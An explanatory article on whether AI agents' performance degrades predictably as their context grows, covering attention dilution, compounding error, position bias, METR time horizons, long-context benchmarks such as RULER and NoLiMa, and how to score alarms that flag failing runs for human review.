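# Agent reliability and context length: does performance degrade predictably, and can the degradation be monitored?

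## What it means for an agent to degrade with context length

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that carries out a task by using software tools. It takes an action, reads the result, and chooses the next action until it finishes or gives up. The model works from a record of everything it has read and written so far, which grows with every action. Language models tend to make more mistakes as this record gets longer, a tendency engineers call context rot. This hardly matters in a short chat, but an agent may work unsupervised for hours, and a mistake from the second hour may already be in a company's files by the time a person looks.

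People who run agents therefore want to know whether the decline is regular enough to plan around. They also want to know whether they can notice a failing run in time to tighten oversight by adding a review, requiring approval for actions, pausing or restarting the run, or handing it over to a person. The answers depend a good deal on what "length" and "predictable" mean.

### One run, from its first step to a nearly full context

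In an imaginary run based on a test task from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a student asks an agent to put all of this term's final exams into a spreadsheet, sorted by start time. Some professors announce their exams on the course website and others send an email.

Before the agent does anything, the model receives about 6,000 tokens of general instructions, descriptions of each tool, and the student's request. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, though the count for the same text varies with the model and the language. At that rate, 6,000 tokens is roughly 4,500 words.

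The agent asks the website for a list of courses and gets back twelve. A step is a decision or action together with its result, so this is one step. The agent then opens the announcements for the first course, then the second. A run, also called a trajectory in papers, is one attempt at the task from first step to last. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, summarizes the design as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

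The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software around it sends the whole record back each time, with the newest result at the end. The context length is the number of tokens in the model's input at a given moment. At step 5 it is 20,000 tokens, including a notice from step 4 that students who handed in a project need not take the statistics final. By step 15 the agent has read all twelve course pages, and the context length is 80,000 tokens. The agent then turns to the mailbox, which is full of long threads and duplicates, and by step 45 the context length has reached 185,000 tokens.

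This agent's model has a context window of 200,000 tokens, which is the largest context length it accepts. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for older ones. Everything counts toward the limit, including tool descriptions, images and the model's own reasoning. An input that is too long produces an error, and on recent models an answer that reaches the limit partway through stops there. The window doesn't measure how well a model works at a given length, so researchers use the effective context length, the longest context at which a model still meets a stated standard on a stated test.

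With 15,000 tokens to spare and some email still unread, the software compacts the context by replacing the older part of the record with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this as available either on request or automatically at a token count the developer sets. If the summary takes 3,000 tokens, the context shrinks to a fraction of its former size and the run continues. But the summary lists the exam dates and omits the notice about statistics, so the finished spreadsheet includes an exam the student doesn't have to take. Anthropic warns that a summary can drop details that seem minor at the time but matter later. After compaction, context length also no longer matches the total amount of text in the run, which never decreases.

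### Four quantities that grow together

By step 45 of this run, the context is about nine times as long as it was at step 5. The notice about statistics, which was near the end of the text at step 5, is now some 165,000 tokens back. The agent has taken forty more steps and could have made a mistake at any of them. The work is also harder, since deciding which of three emails about a room change is the latest takes more care than listing courses. If the agent makes a mistake at step 45, nobody can tell from this run alone whether the cause is the context length, the position of the needed fact, the number of steps or the difficulty of the task.

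Researchers can separate these factors, but usually only one at a time. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) added filler text between short problems and the questions about them. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also dropped when the problem was right next to the question, so position did not explain the decline. This is good evidence about the effect of length, at least for models from 2024, but not about the effect of taking more steps, because each model read one prompt and gave one answer. Researchers also can't simply add up effects from separate studies, since extra length might do little harm on easy tasks and a lot on hard ones.

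*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) held the number of operations fixed and varied how much history the model saw. Success fell faster with a shortened history than with the full one, and Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline. I think this conclusion is premature, because shortening the history also removed the model's record of its own earlier work.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the opposite result on a task where no turn depends on much earlier ones. Keeping only the most recent turns improved performance on that task. Whether shortening the history helps seems to depend on whether the model needs the removed turns.

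Even a carefully designed experiment can fail to hold the other quantities constant. Zeng and colleagues kept the wording of each task fixed and enlarged only the mailbox, website or database behind it, from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, went from 21 tool calls per run to 94, and from 33,000 tokens per run to 1.84 million, partly because older text fell out of its 200,000-token window and the agent had to fetch it again. GPT-5.2, with a window twice as large, went only from 24 calls to 42, so the same increase in material added far fewer steps. Serval (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. A small model worked through 400 easy bookkeeping steps, and its errors in spotting repeated records became several times more frequent after step 200, but the design does not separate the effects of elapsed time, context length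 and the number of records the model had to remember.

Failure can also make a run longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. They describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore measures a task by the minimum number of actions an ideal agent would need, which stays the same however many actions a real agent takes. Without a measure like this, a chart of success against observed length will show a decline even if length does no harm.

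### Reliability and a single success

If the exam agent gets the spreadsheet right once, it can do the task, but it may not succeed the next time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines reliability as success that an agent reproduces over repeated runs, and sorts tasks into those the agent solves every time, sometimes or never. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also counts robustness to small changes and the severity of failures as part of reliability, but repeated success matters most for questions about length.

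An agent's success rate on single attempts can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 47.5% of tasks. For Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. If Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 attempts on only about three tasks in 10,000, so its failures must cluster in particular tasks. A study that runs each task once at each context length could not tell whether a longer context makes a few tasks impossible or makes every task slightly less reliable.

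Within a run, per-step reliability is the probability that the agent carries out a step correctly, given that it carried out all the earlier steps correctly. The hazard is the probability that a fatal error occurs at a step, given that none occurred before it. With a constant hazard of 1% per step, the exam agent would get through 45 steps about 64% of the time.

### Three senses of "predictable"

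The weakest claim about degradation is that, over many runs, agents succeed less often when the context is longer. A stronger claim is that researchers can predict how the success rate changes with length, including how a new model, or a familiar model on a new task, will do at 150,000 tokens. The strongest is that an observer can tell during a single run that the agent is failing.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. In Mittal's study, agents had to follow a hidden chain from one item to another. One model, Qwen2.5-72B, succeeded every time at two and four links, 87% of the time at eight and 13% at sixteen. Its average success rate fell, but the results at two and four links gave no reason to expect that.

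Suppose a forecast correctly predicts that exactly half of all runs that reach 150,000 tokens will fail. An alarm at that length would still interrupt one successful run for every failing one, because the curve gives the failure rate across runs but doesn't identify which runs will fail. It also doesn't settle how the risk of failure, or hazard, changes within a run. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a common form of the curve of success against task length can fit a rising, constant or falling hazard equally well, because tasks differ in difficulty. As length increases, the agent has already failed the hard tasks and those remaining are mostly easy, so the hazard can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Zhao shows that to tell these cases apart, researchers need repeated runs, as well as the same task at two lengths to check that its early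 steps stay equally hard. The answer affects when to oversee a run, since a rising hazard is a reason to check late and a falling one is a reason to check early.

Some failures can also be detected without a theory of context length. Anyone reading the log could have seen that the agent waiting for its reply was stuck. Other failures are harder to see. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended cleanly after valid-looking changes to the records.

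### How to score an alarm

An alarm needs a rule, which can be based on a fixed threshold or a learned estimator. A fixed threshold is a limit set in advance on something countable, such as tokens, steps or hours. A learned estimator is a model fitted to past data that turns signals from a run into an estimate of the risk of failure. The same measures apply to both. Here are ten imaginary runs of the exam task, each with an estimate made partway through and its eventual outcome.

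| Run | Estimated risk of failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | failed |
| 2 | 0.80 | failed |
| 3 | 0.70 | succeeded |
| 4 | 0.60 | failed |
| 5 | 0.30 | succeeded |
| 6 | 0.25 | succeeded |
| 7 | 0.20 | failed |
| 8 | 0.12 | succeeded |
| 9 | 0.08 | succeeded |
| 10 | 0.05 | succeeded |

If the alarm sounds at 0.5 or above, it sounds on runs 1 to 4. It detects three of the four failures, a detection rate of 75%. It also sounds on run 3, which succeeded, so the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs on which the alarm sounds) is one in six, or 17%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how common failure is. If only 20 of 1,000 runs failed, an alarm with the same two rates would catch 15 failures and interrupt about 163 successful runs.

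The AUROC evaluates the estimates without choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Runs 1 and 2 each score higher than all six successes, run 4 scores higher than five, and run 7 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. This is a within-task AUROC, because all ten runs are of one task by one model. Across mixed tasks, a score can achieve a high AUROC merely by being higher on harder tasks.

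Probability estimates are calibrated when they match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Rabanser and colleagues apply this to an agent's own stated confidence, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. In the table, the four highest estimates average 0.75, and three of those four runs failed. The other six average 0.17, and one of the six failed. These estimates are therefore well calibrated, at least in these two groups. Halving every estimate would leave the order and the AUROC unchanged, but the top four would then average 0.375 even though three of those four runs failed. The halved estimates would still work for someone who only wants to review the riskiest runs first, but not for someone who wants to pause any run with more than a 50% risk, because no estimate would exceed 50%.

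Research on human watchkeeping uses a similar pair of ideas. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells a signal from noise, and criterion is how readily the observer says yes. Move the cutoff in the table from 0.5 down to 0.15 and the alarm catches all four failures, but false alarms rise from one in six to three in six. The estimates are no better than before; only the criterion has changed. A standard measure of sensitivity, d′, assumes that scores for signal and for noise follow bell curves of equal width, and gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

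d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. At the 0.5 cutoff, d′ is 0.67 − (−0.97), or about 1.6, though ten runs are far too few for a reliable estimate. A radar operator who reports fewer contacts late in a watch may have become worse at telling a contact from noise, or may only have become more reluctant to report one. Psychologists call this fall in detections the vigilance decrement. Telling the two explanations apart requires the false alarm rate as well as the detection rate.

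## What theory predicts about length and error

There are two main theories of why length should cause errors. According to the diluted attention theory, a model's attention spreads over more tokens as the context grows, so less of it reaches the ones that matter. According to the compounding error theory, a run with more steps has more chances to go wrong. The two theories imply different remedies because dilution depends on the number of tokens, while compounding depends on the number of steps.

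### Diluted attention

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which determine how much information a token takes from the tokens before it. A head computes a relevance score for every available token and raises e to the power of each score. It then divides each result by the sum of all the results. This operation, called softmax, produces positive shares that add up to one.

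Suppose the exam agent is about to write the row for statistics, and a single token in the notice about projects tells it what to do. If that token's score exceeds every other token's by g, and there are n tokens, its share of the attention is

share = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 10, e^g is about 22,000, so the token's share of attention is 73% at 8,000 tokens, 15% at 128,000 and 2% at one million. The share falls because the context contains more of the other tokens, even though the token is just as relevant.

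Solving for g gives the advantage that a token needs to hold a share p:

g = ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

To keep its 73% share, the token needs an advantage of 12.8 at 128,000 tokens and 14.8 at a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves a more general version in which the irrelevant scores vary at random. With a fixed advantage the share falls to zero, and only an advantage that grows with the logarithm of n prevents this. But the logarithm grows slowly, so a context 125 times as long needs an advantage less than 50% larger, and a trained model may well achieve that. Dilution therefore makes long contexts harder for the model, but it doesn't by itself imply that performance must fall.

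A network with finite weights can't produce unlimited attention scores, so there is a hard limit on how much of its attention can go to one token in a long context. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) notes that if all scores lie between −B and B, no token's share can exceed e^(2B)/n in a context of n tokens. This bound has no effect until n exceeds e^(2B), which is about 22,000 tokens for B = 5 and 485 million for B = 10. At a million tokens, the bound could therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on B.

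The formula also treats all the other tokens as equally irrelevant, which isn't true in a real mailbox. If ten of the 8,000 tokens score 9 instead of 0, because they come from similar notices about other exams, the share drops from 73% to 20%. That is nearly as large a drop as adding 120,000 tokens of pure filler would cause, so token count alone is a poor guide to dilution.

Engineers can supply the missing growth by multiplying all scores by the logarithm of n. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes this remedy and a more drastic one, shortlisting a few documents and excluding the rest. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a share of exactly zero, so adding more of them takes no attention away from the relevant ones. How much such fixes help depends on the task. In *Explaining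 Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised one model's score from 92% to 98% when it had to find the right item among several planted in 16,000 tokens. When the model had to trace a value through a chain of variables, the score rose only from 17% to 19%, so dilution is unlikely to be the main reason for that failure.

A small share of attention doesn't always do harm. A head outputs a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, which the network then rescales. If the irrelevant tokens add almost nothing to the mix, rescaling restores the weak signal, as *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes about its own proof of dilution. Measurements do show dilution. *LaPA²* (2025) found that attention to a fixed opening passage fell roughly in inverse proportion to total length. In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive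 Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) found almost no attention to the prompt when small models worked from 1,446 tokens, and much more at 192. But they averaged over all the heads in the last layer, which could hide a single head that still attends strongly to the right token.

If g is fixed, the attention share stays near 100% while n is far below e^g, falls to 50% when n is about e^g, and then roughly halves with each doubling of length. A real model has many heads, each with its own scores, and no source gives a formula for converting attention shares into error rates. The theory therefore predicts that errors become more likely as length grows, but it can't be used to predict the length at which they will occur.

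### Position and training length

Softmax by itself ignores word order, so designers add a position encoding. The common choice, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates the numbers that represent a token by angles that depend on its position, so the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Marwah and colleagues suggest that RoPE adds to dilution because the links it creates weaken with distance. Inputs longer than those in training also contain distances that did not occur in training. Extension methods such as YaRN compress the positions towards the range used in training and adjust how sharp the attention is. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that different heads need different rotation speeds and amounts of sharpening, so one setting for the whole model will suit some heads badly.

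A simpler explanation, from Anthropic's guide to context engineering, is that training data contains more short texts than long ones, so models get less training in connecting distant parts of a text. If that is the main cause, training on more long texts should reduce the problem.

Tests with hidden facts show that models also tend to make better use of the beginning and end of their input than the middle. A small calculation shows where this bias could come from. When a model generates text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, a rule known as the causal mask. In an untrained two-layer network where every token takes the average of everything it can see, the last of 1,000 tokens draws equally on all of them after one layer. The second layer then averages those averages. Token 1 is in all of them and has a large share of the early ones, which cover few tokens, while token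 500 is in only about half of them and never has a share above 1/500. As a result, token 1 has about eleven times the influence of token 500, and the last token has almost none.

The end of the input gets its influence from residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, so the last token's own content passes straight through. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives this for deeper networks and finds the U-shape before any training or position encoding. Training can change the shape, and Chowdhury doesn't call the bias insurmountable. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) had already found that the bias towards early tokens grows with depth and that encodings such as RoPE partly offset it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) combines the mask, the residual connections and the encoding. Across 30 pairings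 of model and dataset, its predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of input tokens than those of simpler calculations.

Position bias can make a fact harder for an agent to use as the run goes on. The notice about statistics arrived at the end of the context, where it was easiest to use, and each new result pushed it further towards the middle.

### Compounding error

The other theory needs no knowledge of how a model works. Suppose a task has H steps, the agent gets each one right with probability r, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. Then

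success = r^H

With a per-step success rate of r = 0.99, an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks. With r = 0.999, it completes 90%. Under these assumptions, the hazard, or chance of failing at each step, is constant, so the agent has a half-life. Half of all runs fail within 69 steps in the first case and within 693 in the second.

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, found signs of such a half-life in data from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For the others it relies on estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR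 fits a curve to the results:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, β sets how steeply the success rate falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster than people do.

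Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced METR's curve with simple exponential decay and got roughly as good a fit with one fewer parameter. Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. The model also predicts that the horizon for 80% success should be 0.32 times the horizon for 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise, and took it as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task.

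Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he concludes that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He accepts the result of Hamilton (2026), which refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a k below 1 means the hazard falls as the task goes on. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and 0.37 for people.

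The choice of curve matters most at the extremes. The table shows the success rate each curve gives when all three have the same 50% horizon. METR's curve has β = 1 here, which is approximately the value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task length, as a multiple of the 50% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| 1/4 | 84% | 74% | 80% |
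| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 2.6% | 5.9% |

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for the other seven. But Ord estimates that the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's. We therefore can't determine the 99% horizon from these data.

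### Mixed tasks

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce a falling k even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work. Zhao proved this, and Ord had pointed it out in a footnote to the original paper. Hamilton, however, interprets a falling k as a sign of improvement, writing that models "get better over time".

If half the tasks in a set have a per-step success rate r of 0.999 and the other half have 0.95, average success at 10 steps is 0.79. Fitting a single r to that figure gives 0.977, which predicts success of 0.10 at 100 steps. The true figure is 0.46, because the easy half still succeeds 90% of the time while the hard half has almost entirely failed. The average hazard, or chance of failing at the next step, drops from 2.6% at the first step to about 0.13% after 100. It hasn't changed in any task, but the average falls because more than 99% of the surviving runs are on easy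 tasks.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the repeated runs by 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If success depended only on the model and how long the task takes people, about 60% of these sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Ord may therefore have given up the constant hazard too readily, since it could still hold within each task.

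Mittal's projections look like another case of mixing. The paper reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects success of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100. If r were 0.61 for every model and task, success would be 2% at 8 steps and practically zero at 100, so the projections only make sense as averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities.

### Difficulty instead of duration

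Agents may also fail long tasks because those tasks are harder, rather than because they offer more chances for error. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a contest between the agent and the task. In a Bradley–Terry model, a player of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). If h is the agent's strength and t is the task's, the agent succeeds with probability h/(h + t), which is METR's curve with β = 1. Replacing h with e^g and t with n − 1 gives the attention formula. Since three different explanations produce the same curve, we cannot infer the mechanism from the curve.

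METR's choice of tasks gives some support to the difficulty reading. METR looks for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since people could easily split them up. But duration isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes, though difficulty rose steadily outside that range.

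Estimates of the horizons are rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The trend across models is more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human times and found that the horizons' doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

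By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds continued exponential progress on some abilities but weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the old relation between human time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks.

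### Recovery and rising hazard

The formula r^H also assumes that errors are final, but agents often notice a failed command and try again. If an agent slips on 1% of steps but immediately repairs 90% of its slips, its rate of unrepaired errors is 0.1% per step, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Its success rate still falls exponentially with task length, but more slowly.

Recovery from errors can also change how the success rate varies with run length. Suppose the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps, but at every later step has a 10% chance of finding and undoing the damage. The share of runs without an uncorrected error then levels off at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. The success rate therefore falls exponentially only if errors persist, as when an agent sends an email that nobody can recall or relies on a wrong figure that it never checks again.

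If dilution makes each step less reliable as the context grows, the hazard should rise. A hazard that climbs steadily from 0.1% at the first step to 1.9% at the hundredth gives the same 37% success over 100 steps as a constant 1%. Under the constant hazard, 61% of runs survive the first 50 steps. Under the rising hazard, 76% do, but fewer than half of those survive the next 50. Extrapolating from a 50-step test would therefore overestimate this agent's success over 100 steps.

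Mittal reports a rising hazard of this kind, but the measured fall in accuracy isn't good evidence that the risk of a first error rises. Average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered after a first error, which came about a third of the way through, so many late steps were wrong only because an earlier one was. Accuracy would fall in the same way under a constant hazard.

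### What should help

If dilution is the main problem, the agent needs less text, especially less text that resembles what it is looking for. Cutting the context from 128,000 tokens to 64,000 raises the share of attention in the worked example from 15% to 26%. Developers can shorten the context by compacting the record or by retrieving only the documents each step requires.

If errors compound, shortening the context does not help by itself. The agent needs fewer or more reliable steps. If each step succeeds with probability r = 0.99, cutting 100 steps to 50 raises the success rate from 37% to 61%, and so does halving the error rate at each step. Checks that catch a mistake before later steps build on it are just as useful. But if long tasks fail mainly because they are hard, dividing them helps only when the pieces are easier than the whole.

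These remedies can interfere with each other. A summary that shortens the context may leave out a fact that the agent then needs ten more steps to find again, and a check after every step adds text to the context.

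## Tests that hide information in long inputs

Researchers can't work out from theory the length at which errors become common, so they have to measure it. The simplest method is to give a model one long text, ask one question about it and score the answer. The model takes no actions, so earlier mistakes can't affect the result. Researchers can change one thing at a time, such as where the needed fact appears, how much text surrounds it, or how closely that text resembles the fact.

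The best-known test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long stretch of essays (the haystack) and asks the model about it. Models with long context windows soon scored almost perfectly. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gives two reasons why these scores are a poor guide to real work. The needle is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it, and the model needs only that one sentence to answer. Later tests make the task harder.

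### Where the fact is

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested how the position of the answer in a model's input affects accuracy. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. They added the most relevant passages they could find that did not contain the answer, for a total of 10, 20 or 30 passages. Then they moved the passage with the answer from the front of the list towards the back. The input contained the same passages each time, so any change in accuracy came from their order.

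The models are now outdated, and the inputs were short by today's standards, with 20 passages coming to about 2,900 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of three models with 20 passages and, for comparison, with no passages and with only the passage that held the answer.

| Model | No passages | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Only the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 88.3% |
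| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude 1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by 22 points as the passage containing the answer moved from first to tenth place, then rose by nine points as it moved toward the end. Chowdhury later derived this U-shape for untrained networks. With the answer in tenth place, the model did slightly worse than when it answered from memory with no passages. Even in 2023, the depth and shape of the curve depended on the model. Claude 1.3's accuracy dipped by only four points, and LongChat-13B's barely recovered at the end.

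The average decline with length also depends on where the tester puts the answers. For the version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window, going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points when the answer came first and by 10 points when it was in the middle, but raised it by a point when the answer came last. With 20 passages, this version scored within 0.3 points of the 4,000-token version at every position, so the larger window itself made almost no difference.

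It's less clear whether models still miss facts in the middle of long inputs. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a small model on questions whose answers could be anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens largely fixed the problem. In *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the software company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber placed needles at 11 depths in tests of 18 models and found no notable effect of position. But when the models had to copy a long string of words containing one odd word, they placed that word correctly most often when it came near the beginning. OpenAI gives a single average score for each range of lengths for its newest models, so its results don't show whether accuracy still dips in the middle.

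### Two definitions of effective context length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also hides information in long inputs but sets harder tasks. Its 13 tasks include finding one needle among similar ones, tracing a value through a chain of variables, picking out the most frequent words in a list, and answering questions from a set of documents. The researchers tested 17 models, which are also no longer current, on 500 examples of each task at each of six lengths, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Almost all the models scored nearly perfectly on the plain needle test, but almost all declined steeply on the new tasks as inputs got longer.

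Hsieh and colleagues reduced each curve to a single number, the effective context length, which is the longest input at which a model's average stays above 85.6%. They used the same threshold for every model, taken from the score of a small older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. *NoLiMa* (2025) instead defines a model's effective length as the longest input at which it keeps 85% of its own score on short inputs.

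The two rules can give quite different results from the same data. In the table below, the scores and the fixed-bar column come from RULER. The last column shows the result of applying the relative rule to those scores, using each model's score at 4,000 tokens as its short-input score.

| Model | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | Effective length, fixed bar | Effective length, relative bar |
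|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| GLM4 9B | 94.7% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 64,000 | at least 128,000 |
| Yi 34B | 93.3% | 91.3% | 87.5% | 83.2% | 77.3% | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| LWM 7B | 82.3% | 73.7% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% | under 4,000 | 16,000 |

LWM 7B, a model with a million-token context window, scores below the fixed threshold at every length. It passes the relative threshold up to 16,000 tokens because that threshold is based on its own short-input score, which is very low. The fixed threshold is useful for checking whether a model's work meets a required standard, and the relative one for judging how much longer inputs harm its performance.

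The choice of rule doesn't explain the most striking disagreement, though. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER and 2,000 on NoLiMa. Under the relative rule, the model would need at most 85% on RULER, because its short-input score can't exceed 100%, and it scores above 85% at 64,000 tokens. So the gap must come from the tasks.

In most needle tests, the question shares words with the needle, so the model can find the needle by matching them. NoLiMa removes nearly all of this overlap. In one example, the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to connect the museum with Helsinki. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Scores fell far less when the questions reused the needle's own words. GPT-4.1 has a million-token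 window, but its effective length on NoLiMa was 16,000 tokens.

This fits the dilution theory reasonably well. If a shared word makes the needle much more relevant than the surrounding text, and a looser association makes it only slightly more relevant, the needle's share of attention will collapse at a much shorter length when the association is loose. But Hong and colleagues point out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require outside knowledge, so the test measures two abilities at once. The relative bar answers part of this objection, because a model that has never heard of the museum would fail on short inputs too. Hong and colleagues also ran a cleaner version of the experiment. For each question, they wrote eight needles that answered it but varied in how similar their meaning was to the question's. Models handled even the dissimilar needles well in short inputs, but accuracy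 on those needles fell fastest as the input grew.

A model's effective length also doesn't show how its score changes as inputs get longer. Llama 3.1 70B lost only 1.7 points over the three doublings from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Extending that trend would predict about 94% at 128,000 tokens, but the model scored 66.6%. GLM4, which has the same effective length under the fixed threshold, scored 83.1% at 128,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues found a more regular decline in the LWM models, which lost a roughly constant number of points with each doubling as long as the input was no longer than those in training. Beyond that length, performance dropped abruptly. Forecasting therefore worked for one family of models within its training length, and that length isn't always public.

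Some errors are easier to detect than others. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of Yi 34B's output on one word-counting task was text copied from the worked example at the start of the prompt, which a simple program could catch. On question answering, the same model drifted towards the answers it gave without any documents, and a reader would have to check the documents to notice. Hsieh and colleagues warn that they could not confirm that their artificial tasks represent realistic ones.

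### Distractors and repeated words

It's hard to tell from the RULER and NoLiMa averages how much performance depends on the surrounding text. Hong and colleagues at Chroma tested this in 2025 on models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma stands to gain if models handle long inputs badly, because it sells retrieval software, which picks out the relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. But it published its code, and university researchers have found similar declines in performance.

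One of the team's questions was about the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The needle contained that advice, and the distractors were sentences that nearly answered the question, such as one about a professor's advice and one about the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others, and these differences also widened as the input grew.

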